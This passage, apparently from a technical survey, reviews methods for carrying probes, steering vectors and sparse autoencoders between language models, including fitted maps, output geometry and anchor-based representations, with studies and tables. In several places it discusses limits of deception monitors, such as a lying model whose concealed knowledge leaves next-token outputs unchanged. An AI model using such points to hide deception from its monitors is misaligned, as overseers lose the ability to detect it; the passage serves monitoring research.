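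The penalty also shrinks the map's weights, most strongly along directions in which the source activations vary least. If the squared deviations along a direction add up to *s* over all texts, ridge regression keeps a fraction *s*/(*s* + α) of the weight that an unpenalised fit would give that direction. With α = 100, a direction with *s* = 10,000 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and one with *s* = 1 keeps 1 per cent. The map could therefore lose most of the direction that separates lies from honest mistakes, if the activations vary little along it.

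Researchers check the map by applying it to texts that weren't used to fit it and computing *R*², where 1 again means a perfect match. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models reached an *R*² of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the questions and reviews they used to test probes and steering vectors.

Even so, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes. This is the strongest evidence that one map fitted on ordinary text can work between families. A probe can transfer well despite a poor overall fit because it uses only one direction, whereas *R*² covers all of them and gives most weight to those that vary most. If a map perfectly reconstructs directions that hold a fifth of the variation and misses the rest, its *R*² is 0.2, but a probe that reads one of those directions transfers without loss.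 A probe could also fail completely under a map with an *R*² of 0.95. It is therefore worth checking how well the map reconstructs the probe's score, as well as the whole activation.

The choice of texts used to fit the maps also matters. Lee and Kondor used unlabelled texts from the task's own training data. This should give a better fit on the kind of text the probe will be used on, but it is an easier test than fitting on unrelated text.

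There is no standard way to choose the layers. Sadeghi and Becker took a layer about 44 per cent of the way through each model. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer that matched it best. Their score reduces both sets of activations to their main directions, then measures how well weighted sums of one correlate with weighted sums of the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does not assume that each layer has a single counterpart.

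### Stitching together models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues studied three pairs of models, each from one family: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, so every token gives a pair of activations. The study's 180,000 web texts therefore provided far more data than one activation per text would have.

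They trained two affine maps together, one "up" from the smaller model (*U*) and one "down" from the larger (*D*). For each token, the training loss was

‖*U*(*h*ᴬ) − *h*ᴮ‖² + ‖*D*(*h*ᴮ) − *h*ᴬ‖² + ‖*D*(*U*(*h*ᴬ)) − *h*ᴬ‖² + ‖*U*(*D*(*h*ᴮ)) − *h*ᴮ‖²

with each term averaged over the entries. The first two terms reward accurate conversion. The last two reward round trips that end where they started.

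Chen and colleagues tested the maps by stitching the models together. They ran text through the early layers of one model, converted the activations with the map, and fed them into the later layers of the other model to predict the next token. The table gives the prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, so lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
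|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that predictions stay close to those of the original models and that the smaller model limits the result. This fits GPT-2, where the small model stitched into the medium one predicts about as well as the small model alone. In the other two pairs, the stitched models do worse than either original, so a lot of information is lost somewhere, even between models of the same family. Stitching Gemma 2B into 9B gives a loss 0.76 higher than 2B alone, which means the correct token typically gets less than half the probability that 2B gives it.

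The round trips from the smaller model to the larger and back look much better, raising the loss by less than 1 per cent in every pair. But this is weak evidence that the models are alike, because a larger space can hold a copy of the smaller model's activations in almost any arrangement, and the training rewarded maps that could recover the copy.

Chen and colleagues moved probes from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one and tested them on eight classification datasets. An ordinary linear probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. The researchers also tested probes that read between 1 and 50 entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Without retraining, these beat probes that read randomly chosen entries on most datasets, but they did badly at recognising programming languages and human languages. After retraining on the same transferred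 entries, which required labelled examples from the larger model, they nearly matched probes built in that model, so the information had survived the map.

**Steering vectors.** For Gemma, the researchers built vectors to make the model answer in another language, using the difference between its average activations on that language and on English. They then gave the model 163 prompts that didn't mention a language and counted the answers in the intended one. They tested 20 languages, including these seven:

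| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 67% | 9% | 53% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked 32 per cent of the time and the transferred ones 22 per cent. Six of the transferred vectors worked on more than half the prompts, while twelve worked on 4 per cent or fewer. For French and Dutch, the transferred vector beat the 9B model's own, but mainly because the model's own vector hardly worked. This shows that the 9B model has a usable direction for French that subtracting averages failed to find.

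Vectors for common languages transferred better. Chen and colleagues measured how common each language was in the same collection of web text they used to fit the maps, so one likely explanation is that the maps were fitted on very little Greek or Czech. A similar problem may explain the weak results for vectors meant to make the model follow formatting instructions. They took these vectors from the end of a chat prompt, which contains special formatting tokens that were absent from the text used to fit the map. They also had only about ten pairs of examples for some instructions, so the vectors themselves were noisy.

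**Sparse autoencoders.** An autoencoder reads activations and then writes new ones, so moving it takes both maps. The encoder transfers by the rule for probes and the decoder by the rule for steering vectors. If *P* is the matrix of the up map, *R* the matrix of the down map, and *p* and *r* their fixed vectors, the new autoencoder has

encoder: *RW*ₑ, with bias *rW*ₑ + *b*ₑ

decoder: *W*_d*P*, with bias *b*_d*P* + *p*

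The transferred autoencoder needed more training before it was useful. In the Pythia pair, the share of variation it failed to explain rose from 0.17 in the smaller model to 0.52 in the larger. The share rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma. This is partly because the transferred autoencoder can use no more independent directions than the smaller model's activation vectors have entries, so it misses anything the larger model stores in other directions.

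The transferred autoencoder, though, gave the savings of 30 to 50 per cent mentioned earlier when used as a starting point for further training. Training the map took about 1 per cent of the computation needed to train an autoencoder. The saving assumes that somebody has already trained an autoencoder for the smaller model, and for small dictionaries the computation spent on the map can cancel it out.

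Some dictionary entries transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues sorted them by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content. Entries that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Entries that depended on content tended to transfer either very well or badly. A safety monitor would usually depend on content, so good average results are weak evidence that a particular monitor will transfer.

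### A map fitted on the vocabulary

A map can also come from the vectors that models store for each token, which Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. A model has an embedding for each token it reads and an unembedding for each token it might produce. The model uses the unembedding to score how well its token fits the final activation. Some models use the same vectors for both.

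For each model, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarities between all pairs of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these similarities between models of the same family. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and for the unembeddings of Llama 3, and close to 1 between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama model. They were low for Gemma 2 and for the input embeddings of the Llama models that store separate input and output vectors, so models in the same family don't always arrange tokens similarly.

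To compare local geometry, the researchers rebuilt each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. Rotating, scaling or shifting all the vectors leaves these weights unchanged. For most tokens, the weights were very similar in different models of a family, which means that the token had the same neighbours in each model and roughly the same position among them.

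Lee and colleagues also counted how many directions it took to capture 95 per cent of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. The counts correlated well between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. They take this as a sign that the vectors lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, but for the tokens they list from GPT-2 medium, the counts ran from 508 to 635, far above the dimension of the curves and loops in claim 1.

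Their transfer method, Emb2Emb, uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens in the source model to those of the same tokens in the target. It then applies this matrix to a steering vector from a middle layer. The method needs no text, but the two models must share tokens. Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. On multiple-choice questions, the transferred vectors mostly shifted the answers in the same way as the target's own vectors. In GPT-2, transferred vectors reduced toxic text about as well as the original ones in most cases.

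Emb2Emb's success is surprising because its matrix seems to follow the wrong transfer rule. An unembedding computes a score from an activation, as a probe does, so a map between unembeddings should convert probes, not steering vectors. The rules for probes and steering vectors agree only when the map is a rotation, apart from overall scale. The success therefore suggests that models of different sizes within a family are close to rotated copies of each other. But this is a loose test, since a vector that points only partly in the right direction can still shift a model's answers.

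### Raw directions and different families

Some evidence that seems to count against the view comes from probes that nobody aligned across models. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, trained separate empathy probes in Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model without safety training. Each probe separated empathic from unempathic texts almost perfectly in its own model. On 12 texts written by Phi-3, the Phi-3 probe's scores had a correlation of −0.06 with the Qwen probe's and 0.18 with the Llama probe's. Cadile concludes that the empathy directions are specific to each model.

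Comparing raw directions would be a weak test of that conclusion. A quarter turn like the one between models A and B puts equivalent probes at right angles, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. A cosine near zero could therefore come from a shared concept in different coordinates or from a concept the models don't share.

Cadile's correlations compare the scores of three probes, each of which read its own model. The probes' directions can't be compared directly because the models' activations have different numbers of entries (3,072, 3,584 and 4,096). With 12 texts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen and from −0.44 to 0.68 for the Llama model, so they don't rule out fairly strong agreement. All three probes also sorted the original test texts almost perfectly, so they must largely agree on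 those. The low correlations may show that the probes generalise poorly to new kinds of text. They are very weak evidence against affine maps, which Cadile didn't fit and says would be necessary.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests raw values for comparison by applying probes directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and activation vectors with 4,096 entries. The probes don't transfer reliably. This confirms that models of the same width don't necessarily share coordinates, but the paper doesn't test whether a map would help.

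A small study posted on a forum did fit maps, and its results are a more serious challenge. Its author, who was new to the field, compared six models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters on 10,000 texts. Debiased CKA peaked at about 0.2 between model families and at 0.91 between two sizes of Llama. The author reports that similarity was four to nine times as high within the Llama family as between families.

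The maps followed the same pattern. A topic probe moved from the smaller Llama to the larger was 97 per cent accurate, compared with 98.6 per cent for the larger model's own probe. Probes moved between Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B were about 71 per cent accurate for topic and 64 per cent for toxic text, and close to guessing for sentiment.

The direction of the difference is believable because it fits what Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found within families. Its size is less certain. The study included only one pair of models from the same family, and Meta made both by pruning its 8-billion-parameter Llama, so they are partly versions of one model. The study also tested probes on only one pair from different families. For that pair, a map fitted on the topic task's own texts did no better than guessing, while one fitted on general text reached 71 per cent. This suggests a problem with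 the fitting as well as a difference between the models.

Sadeghi and Becker's results, from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, are much better and should count for more, although they cover only three models and a few concepts. Model size may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used different texts, tasks and layers. No study in this group varied size alone while keeping the fitting method fixed.

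### Whether a good map means that distances match

Shared global geometry between the models would count against claim 3, but we can't infer it from a good linear fit alone. In the earlier example with three stretched points, the linear map was exact, yet a third of the neighbours changed.

To find out how much a map between two models needs to stretch, one can fit a second map that can only rotate and see how much worse it does. Murphy and Brostow did this for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the maps on 6,000 words, then used the maps to carry the directions for 300 other words into the target model and steered it with the results. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, so they recorded the effect on 2,499 other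 words and compared it with the effect of the target model's own direction.

| Map | Correlation, middle layers | Correlation, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, with stretching based on each model's own variation | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Any linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Rotation alone did 92 per cent as well as the free map. When the maps were fitted on activations instead of these word directions, the correlations were 0.81 for rotation and 0.89 for the free map. The second row closes most of the gap, which suggests that the models differ mainly by a rotation and some stretching along their main directions of variation.

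Murphy and Brostow offer part of an explanation. The argument that a network's next layer could undo any invertible linear map leaves out normalisation. Most current language models normalise an activation before passing it to each block of a layer, often by dividing it by its length. If the coordinates change by *M*, the block receives *Mh*/‖*Mh*‖ instead of *h*/‖*h*‖. A fixed matrix in the block can undo this for every *h* only if ‖*Mh*‖/‖*h*‖ never varies, which makes *M* a rotation times a constant. Normalisation therefore fixes the angles within each model. It doesn't explain why two models should arrive at similar angles, which Murphy and Brostow leave as a conjecture.

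These results count against claim 3 as a general statement about language models, because a map close to a rotation preserves the broad pattern of distances. They are weaker evidence about close neighbours, because a map with an *R*² of 0.6 leaves a typical error of √0.4, or about 0.63, times a text's typical distance from the average. Texts much closer together than that can easily change places in the ranking of neighbours. A probe can therefore transfer well through a map between two models even if the models differ in which texts are nearest to each other and how far apart they are.

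## The view that the shared geometry lies in the outputs

Bello and colleagues explained linear maps between models by supposing that the models build their activations from the same features. Another explanation is that the maps follow from the models' outputs. If two models make the same predictions, their final activations must be related by a linear map because of how the last layer computes predictions from them. On this view, the outputs are also the natural place to compare models.

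### What identical outputs guarantee

In its last step, a language model gives every token a score, or logit, of *u*·*h*, where *u* is the token's unembedding and *h* is the final activation. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ·*h*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ·*h*)

Suppose models A and B both have final activations with *d* entries and give every token the same score on every input. Lee and Kondor pick *d* tokens whose vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The scores of these tokens give *d* equations for the *d* unknown entries, so they determine the activation completely. If *U*ᴬ and *U*ᴮ hold the vectors of the chosen tokens, one per row, then

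*U*ᴮ*h*ᴮ = *U*ᴬ*h*ᴬ, and so *h*ᴮ = (*U*ᴮ)⁻¹*U*ᴬ*h*ᴬ

The matrix (*U*ᴮ)⁻¹*U*ᴬ is the same for every input, so one invertible linear map converts all of A's final activations into B's. The token vectors follow the transfer rule for probes.

The proof assumes that the two models have the same width and vocabulary, and that their activations and token vectors vary in every direction. If no input moved the activation along some direction, we couldn't tell from the outputs what the map does in that direction. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that the condition on tokens is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries in each activation.

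Identical probabilities are slightly weaker evidence than identical scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lee and Kondor therefore subtract one token's score from all the others and apply the argument to the differences. The activations still differ only by a linear map. If the model also adds a fixed bias to each token's score, B can shift all its activations by a fixed vector and adjust the biases to cancel the shift. The map is then affine, *h*ᴮ = *Mh*ᴬ + *b*.

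Roeder and colleagues had published a linear version of this result in 2021. It belongs to identifiability theory, which covers how much a model's outputs determine about its internal workings.

The theorem supports the view that values carry over after a linear map, but it doesn't guarantee shared neighbours. The map may stretch one axis fourfold, which changed a third of the nearest neighbours in the earlier example. Murphy and Brostow's argument about normalisation could rule such maps out. If both models normalise the final activation before computing the scores, and their outputs are identical, their final activations could differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the neighbours would match exactly.

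The guarantee also covers only the last layer. Model A might compute in its middle layers whether a statement is true and discard the result before the last layer, while model B never computes it. Their outputs could be identical, but no map could transfer A's truth probe to B. Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may follow weaker or more complicated rules, and Nielsen and colleagues call the question an open problem. Sadeghi and Becker's successful transfers used layers less than halfway through the models, so the theorem doesn't explain them.

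### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained models never agree exactly. Lee and Kondor prove a version for approximate agreement, again for models of equal width. Let ε be the typical difference between the two models' lists of scores. Let σ be the smallest change in B's scores that a step of length 1 in its activation can cause, whatever the direction. Then some linear map reproduces B's activations with a typical error of at most

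ε / σ

If ε is 1 and σ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 10. The theorem therefore guarantees little about directions that barely affect the scores, and a monitor might read one of those directions.

Close scores are also a demanding condition, because training compares probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

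Each token *a* counts in proportion to its probability under *p*, so disagreements about very unlikely tokens hardly matter. Suppose two models label a picture of a truck, with these invented probabilities:

| Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Car | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |
| Ship | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

The KL divergence between A and B is only 0.007. But A gives "car" about a thousand times the probability that B does, and its score for "car" relative to "truck" differs from B's by 6.9. Since the scores determine the activations, models with nearly the same predictions can have very different activations.

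Nielsen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the KL divergence is. They start with a model whose activations form one group for each most likely label. In a second model, they rearrange the groups and move the label vectors with them. Each input stays equally close to the vector of its own label, so the top prediction doesn't change, but the groups now have different neighbours. Making the label vectors longer makes both models more confident and brings their predictions together, while the activations stay where they were. The researchers checked this with simulated models, using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates the activations exactly:

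| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something similar happened in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Two training runs ended with almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but one network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

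This isn't a real-life case of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. The final activations also had only two entries, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks had more similar predictions and activations. Language models are much wider than any of these networks, so such rearrangements may be rarer in them.

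A later paper by the same group, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces KL divergence with the distance between the scores themselves:

logit distance² = average over inputs of ‖*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ‖²

Here *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the two models' lists of scores, each shifted to average zero. For the truck picture, the distance is 9.8, so it registers the disagreement that KL divergence misses. The paper proves that a small logit distance does guarantee nearly linear agreement between final activations. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability ever falls below some minimum τ, and even then the bound is loose:

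logit distance² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million.

This matters for distillation, in which engineers train a student model to imitate a teacher. On a set of pictures with labelled attributes, a student trained to minimise KL divergence, the usual loss, largely lost the teacher's linearly readable attributes, while a student trained to match the teacher's scores kept them much better. Engineers who use the usual loss therefore can't assume that a probe will transfer to the student just because the predictions do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports better results, but for successors of the base model in which the probe was built.

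### Comparing models by their predictions

A researcher can compare networks' outputs directly instead of trying to infer activations from them. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, Picozzi argues that outputs are the better basis for comparison because they don't depend on a network's internal coordinates.

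Picozzi measures how far apart two predictions are by their Fisher–Rao distance:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = 2 arccos Σ √(*p*(*a*)*q*(*a*))

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that one model assigns to the next token after two different texts, and the sum runs over all tokens *a*. Because the probabilities in each prediction add up to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the distance is twice the angle between the two points. It is 0 for identical predictions and π, about 3.14, for predictions with no possible token in common. If one text makes "yes" 90 per cent likely and "no" 10 per cent, and another text reverses them, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 1.85.

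Chentsov's theorem gives a reason for using this distance. Up to overall scale, only one way of measuring small differences between distributions stays the same under every transformation that preserves the statistical information, and this distance comes from it.

The experiment used 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, which make 19,900 pairs. For each pair, Picozzi computed the distance between a model's predictions for the two beginnings, then compared models by applying RSA to these distances. Each distance compares predictions from the same model, so the models need not share a vocabulary or a width. The ten models had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and included transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks.

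| What the distances compare | Mean rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Next-token predictions | 0.88 |
| Activations in a middle layer, by angle | 0.62 |
| Activations in the last layer, by angle | 0.61 |

Outputs agreed better than either layer in all 29 pairs of models that differed in both family and tokenizer. The agreement doesn't seem to come from superficial features of the text. At least 98 per cent of it remained after Picozzi controlled for similar spelling or for the predictions of a simple model that counts short word sequences. The tokenizers don't explain it either, since the result was almost the same when he compared predictions of only the first byte of the remaining text.

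The lower figure for last-layer activations probably means that some directions strongly affect the angles between activations but hardly affect the next token. It can't mean that the activations lack the shared information, because a model computes its predictions from its last activation, which must therefore contain all the information in them. A comparison that first allowed a linear map between the activations might find a smaller gap.

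Picozzi also applied random stretching maps to the activations and compensated for them later in the network. The compensation kept output agreement constant, but CKA, RSA and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score all fell. Neighbourhoods in activation space are therefore no more robust to stretching than distances are. But trained models appear to differ by less stretching than this, since Murphy and Brostow's maps between language models were close to rotations.

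The strongest support for relations over values comes from pairs of models with the same tokenizer, whose predictions we can compare token by token. The distance between the two models' square-rooted probabilities for the same text was typically 0.30 to 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.41. Yet the rank agreement for these pairs was 0.76 to 0.83. Two models can differ noticeably about the next word and still largely agree on which texts have similar continuations.

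This view differs from claim 3, that models agree on neighbours more than on distances. Picozzi's score uses the order of all the distances, short and long. If models agree this well on the whole arrangement of their outputs, there is little reason to single out neighbours when comparing outputs.

Picozzi also trained a probe to sort prompts into eight categories of meaning, using the Fisher–Rao distances from each prompt to a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors. The probe was right 72 per cent of the time within one model and 66 per cent of the time when given distances from a different model. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so the probe kept about 90 per cent of its above-chance accuracy without anyone fitting a map between the models.

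He then split each model's distances into a part common to all the models and a remainder specific to that model. The transferred probe scored 70 per cent with only the common part, but did worse than guessing with the remainder. So relations alone can be enough to transfer a simple classifier from one model to another, at least for categories that affect what comes next in the text.

### Why the outputs agree

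Language models learn by predicting text, so agreement between their outputs is less surprising than agreement between their activations. Two perfect predictors of the same text would give identical probabilities, so all the distances between their predictions would match. Picozzi proves that for imperfect predictors with the same set of possible outputs, smaller prediction errors put a tighter limit on how much these distances can differ between the two models.

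He also ran a controlled test that the studies of shared shapes lacked, comparing models of similar accuracy trained on deliberately different text. He built eight pairs of small artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally predictable, but differed in which tokens followed which contexts. A transformer and two kinds of recurrent network learned each language. Switching languages reproduced more than 99 per cent of the built-in difference in geometry, measured in squared distances, while switching architectures changed the geometry almost not at all.

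This is good evidence that the training text determines the geometry of the outputs. That claim is nearly true by definition, though, because a model that predicts a language accurately must reproduce that language's probabilities. The evidence doesn't show whether the text also determines the geometry of the activations, because accurate models can still use different coordinates there.

The argument also weakens for chat models. After learning to predict text, these models are usually trained further with rewards for helpful or harmless answers. Two companies may reward different answers, in which case the proof no longer implies that their models' outputs will converge. Moving a monitor between two such models is a common practical case, for which 0.88 may be too optimistic.

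### What a model does not say

The car dealer example shows the limits of output geometry for lie detection. Suppose a model plays the dealer and writes "This car has never been in an accident", once as a lie and once as an honest mistake. If it assigns the same next-token probabilities in both cases, the Fisher–Rao distance between them is 0 at every token, and no tool that reads only those predictions can tell them apart. A probe on a middle layer might, if that layer represents what the dealer knows. Lee and Kondor describe this as the common premise of work on detecting hidden knowledge, which looks for information that is easier to read from activations than to get by asking the model.

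A prediction contains more than the word the model writes. A lying model might give the word "crash" a slightly higher probability than an honest one, even if it never writes the word. Picozzi cites research showing that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from the next-token probabilities alone. But Fisher–Rao distance gives little weight to changes in such small probabilities. If the probability of "crash" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the distance is only 0.04. The natural logarithm of that probability rises by 2.3, so a probe that reads scores would have a better chance of detecting the change.

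Output geometry can also serve as a ruler inside the network. For a small change δ to an activation at any layer, Picozzi uses the approximation

KL between the old and new predictions ≈ ½ δᵀ*G*δ

The matrix *G* combines how a change at this layer alters the final activation with how the final activation alters the probabilities. In 99 tests across 11 models, the median ratio of the measured change to the predicted change was 1.000. Changing the coordinates doesn't affect this measure as long as *G* changes with them, which solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates for tools that deal with a model's behaviour.

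Picozzi suggests using this measure to decide which internal features to examine first in audits for deception and other unwanted behaviour. He tested it by switching off features of a sparse autoencoder in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Over 303 tests, the predicted effect had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in the output, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature was active.

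However, this ranking could put the wrong features first when the goal is to find concealed knowledge. A direction that records "this statement is false" but doesn't affect the next token has a length of zero under *G*, even if a probe can read it clearly. The direction may still affect the output several sentences later, when the text has to stay consistent with the statement. Extending the measure to longer continuations might therefore catch some features that the next-token version misses.

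Picozzi also proposes comparing successive versions of a model on a fixed set of prompts. This could work across changes of architecture and tokenizer, without labelled examples or access to activations. An auditor would need to look at what is specific to each version, because the part common to many models would hide a change in only one. A large shift would show that the model's behaviour had changed, but not whether it had become deceptive. A new version that concealed something but made the same predictions on those prompts would show no shift.

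## Whether neighbour relations alone can carry a tool

Picozzi's probe classified prompts by their distances to a fixed set of other prompts, and it worked in a second model without a map between the two models. Other researchers had already used the same idea on activations. Their results come closest to testing claim 4, that tools built on neighbours transfer better than tools built on values. But most of these methods use distances, so they don't test neighbours alone.

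### Anchors instead of coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a set of chosen inputs, called anchors. The method has four steps:

1. Choose *m* anchors, for example 300 texts.
2. Run them through the source model and record their activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ.
3. Replace every other activation *h* with the list *r*(*h*) = (cos(*h*, *a*₁), …, cos(*h*, *a*ₘ)), where cos is the cosine similarity, and train a classifier on these lists.
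4. Run the same anchors through the target model, compute the lists there, and give them to the unchanged classifier.

The list has one entry per anchor, so its length doesn't depend on the model's width. Nobody has to fit a map or label examples from the target.

Take the activation (1, 1) and the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the coordinates of all three has these effects on the list:

| Change | Similarity to first anchor | Similarity to second anchor |
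|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Quarter turn | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Doubling every entry | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multiplying the first entry by 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Adding (3, 0) | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The list of neighbours therefore stays the same under rotation and uniform scaling, but a general linear map can change it. Adding a fixed vector can also change it, unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation.

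A relative representation contains much more than a list of neighbours, because it includes a number for every anchor, however distant. The classifier can use the exact values. If it transfers, the two models must agree fairly well on angles to distant anchors as well as near ones. Such transfer is therefore evidence of shared global geometry, although claim 3 is that models share less of it.

Moschella and colleagues first tried the method on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 anchors and about 20,000 words. A word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the word itself. But only about five or six of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets (the number shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists, was 0.34 to 0.39). So a word's similarities to the anchors can identify it across models even when many of its neighbours differ.

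They then trained text classifiers on one language model and applied them to another. The models were BERT, in two versions, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, all much smaller than current language models. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 100:

| Task | Anchors, same model | Anchors, different model | Raw values, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 88 | 76 | 21 |
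| Topic (DBpedia) | 97 | 80 | 7 |
| Good or bad review (Amazon) | 85 | 72 | 50 |
| Exact star rating (Amazon) | 49 | 33 | 19 |

The method also worked across languages, using pairs of translated texts as anchors. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 90 in English, 83 in Spanish and 66 in Japanese.

### Anchors compared with fitted maps

Raw values were an easy method to beat. Some of the same researchers made a harder comparison a year later. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, used the anchors to fit a map from one model's activations to another's, then applied the second model's ordinary classifier. Both methods therefore had the same paired inputs. These are the average accuracies on seven of the nine datasets:

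| Dataset | No transfer | Relative representations | Fitted rotation | Fitted affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (text) | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| AG News (text) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| IMDB (text) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
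| CIFAR-100, 100 narrow classes | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The fitted maps beat relative representations on all nine datasets. The size of the gap is less certain, because relative representations did far worse on TREC and DBpedia than in the first study. The second study used more encoders and a different classifier, a linear support vector machine, which may not have suited relative representations. Regardless of the gap's size, the fitted maps have a practical advantage because they work with existing classifiers, whereas relative representations need a new one.

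A short calculation suggests why the maps do better. Suppose all activations have length 1, so that cosine similarity is just the inner product. A linear probe with weight *w*ⱼ on anchor *j* then gives the score

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ·*h*) = (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ)·*h*

This is an ordinary linear probe whose direction is a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. Call that direction *v* in the source. In the target, the same weights apply to the target's activations for the anchors. If a matrix *M* turns source activations into target activations, the new direction is

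Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*Ma*ⱼ = *Mv*

So an anchored probe does transfer a direction, using the anchors as an implicit map. It does this by the rule for steering vectors, which works for a probe only when *M* is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a fitted rotation also assumes that angles match, and it still beat the anchors. The rotation is fitted to all the anchors at once, which averages out their individual mismatches, whereas an anchored probe passes on the mismatch at any anchor it weights heavily.

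Anchored probes should work best between models that are close to rotated copies of each other. Murphy and Brostow's results suggest that many language models are. They steered late layers towards a chosen word, and in 49 of 56 model pairs a fitted rotation made that word the top candidate at least as often as a free linear map did. But they fitted these maps on directions that promote words, and a rotation did somewhat less well on ordinary activations.

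### Anchored monitors in newer language models

The newest test of relative representations is *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Bakker and Louizos of Qualcomm. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector and measured its angle to the vector built the same way for each of 300 or 600 anchors. This avoids having to match layers between models, although layers with longer activations count for more.

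They trained linear probes on these angles in one model and applied them unchanged to others. The trivia and safety tests used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and the mathematics test used four models. When several source models were available, they chose the probe that had transferred best among those models, without using labels from the target. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

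| What the probe predicts | Anchored probe trained in the target | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer of two (MMLU) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
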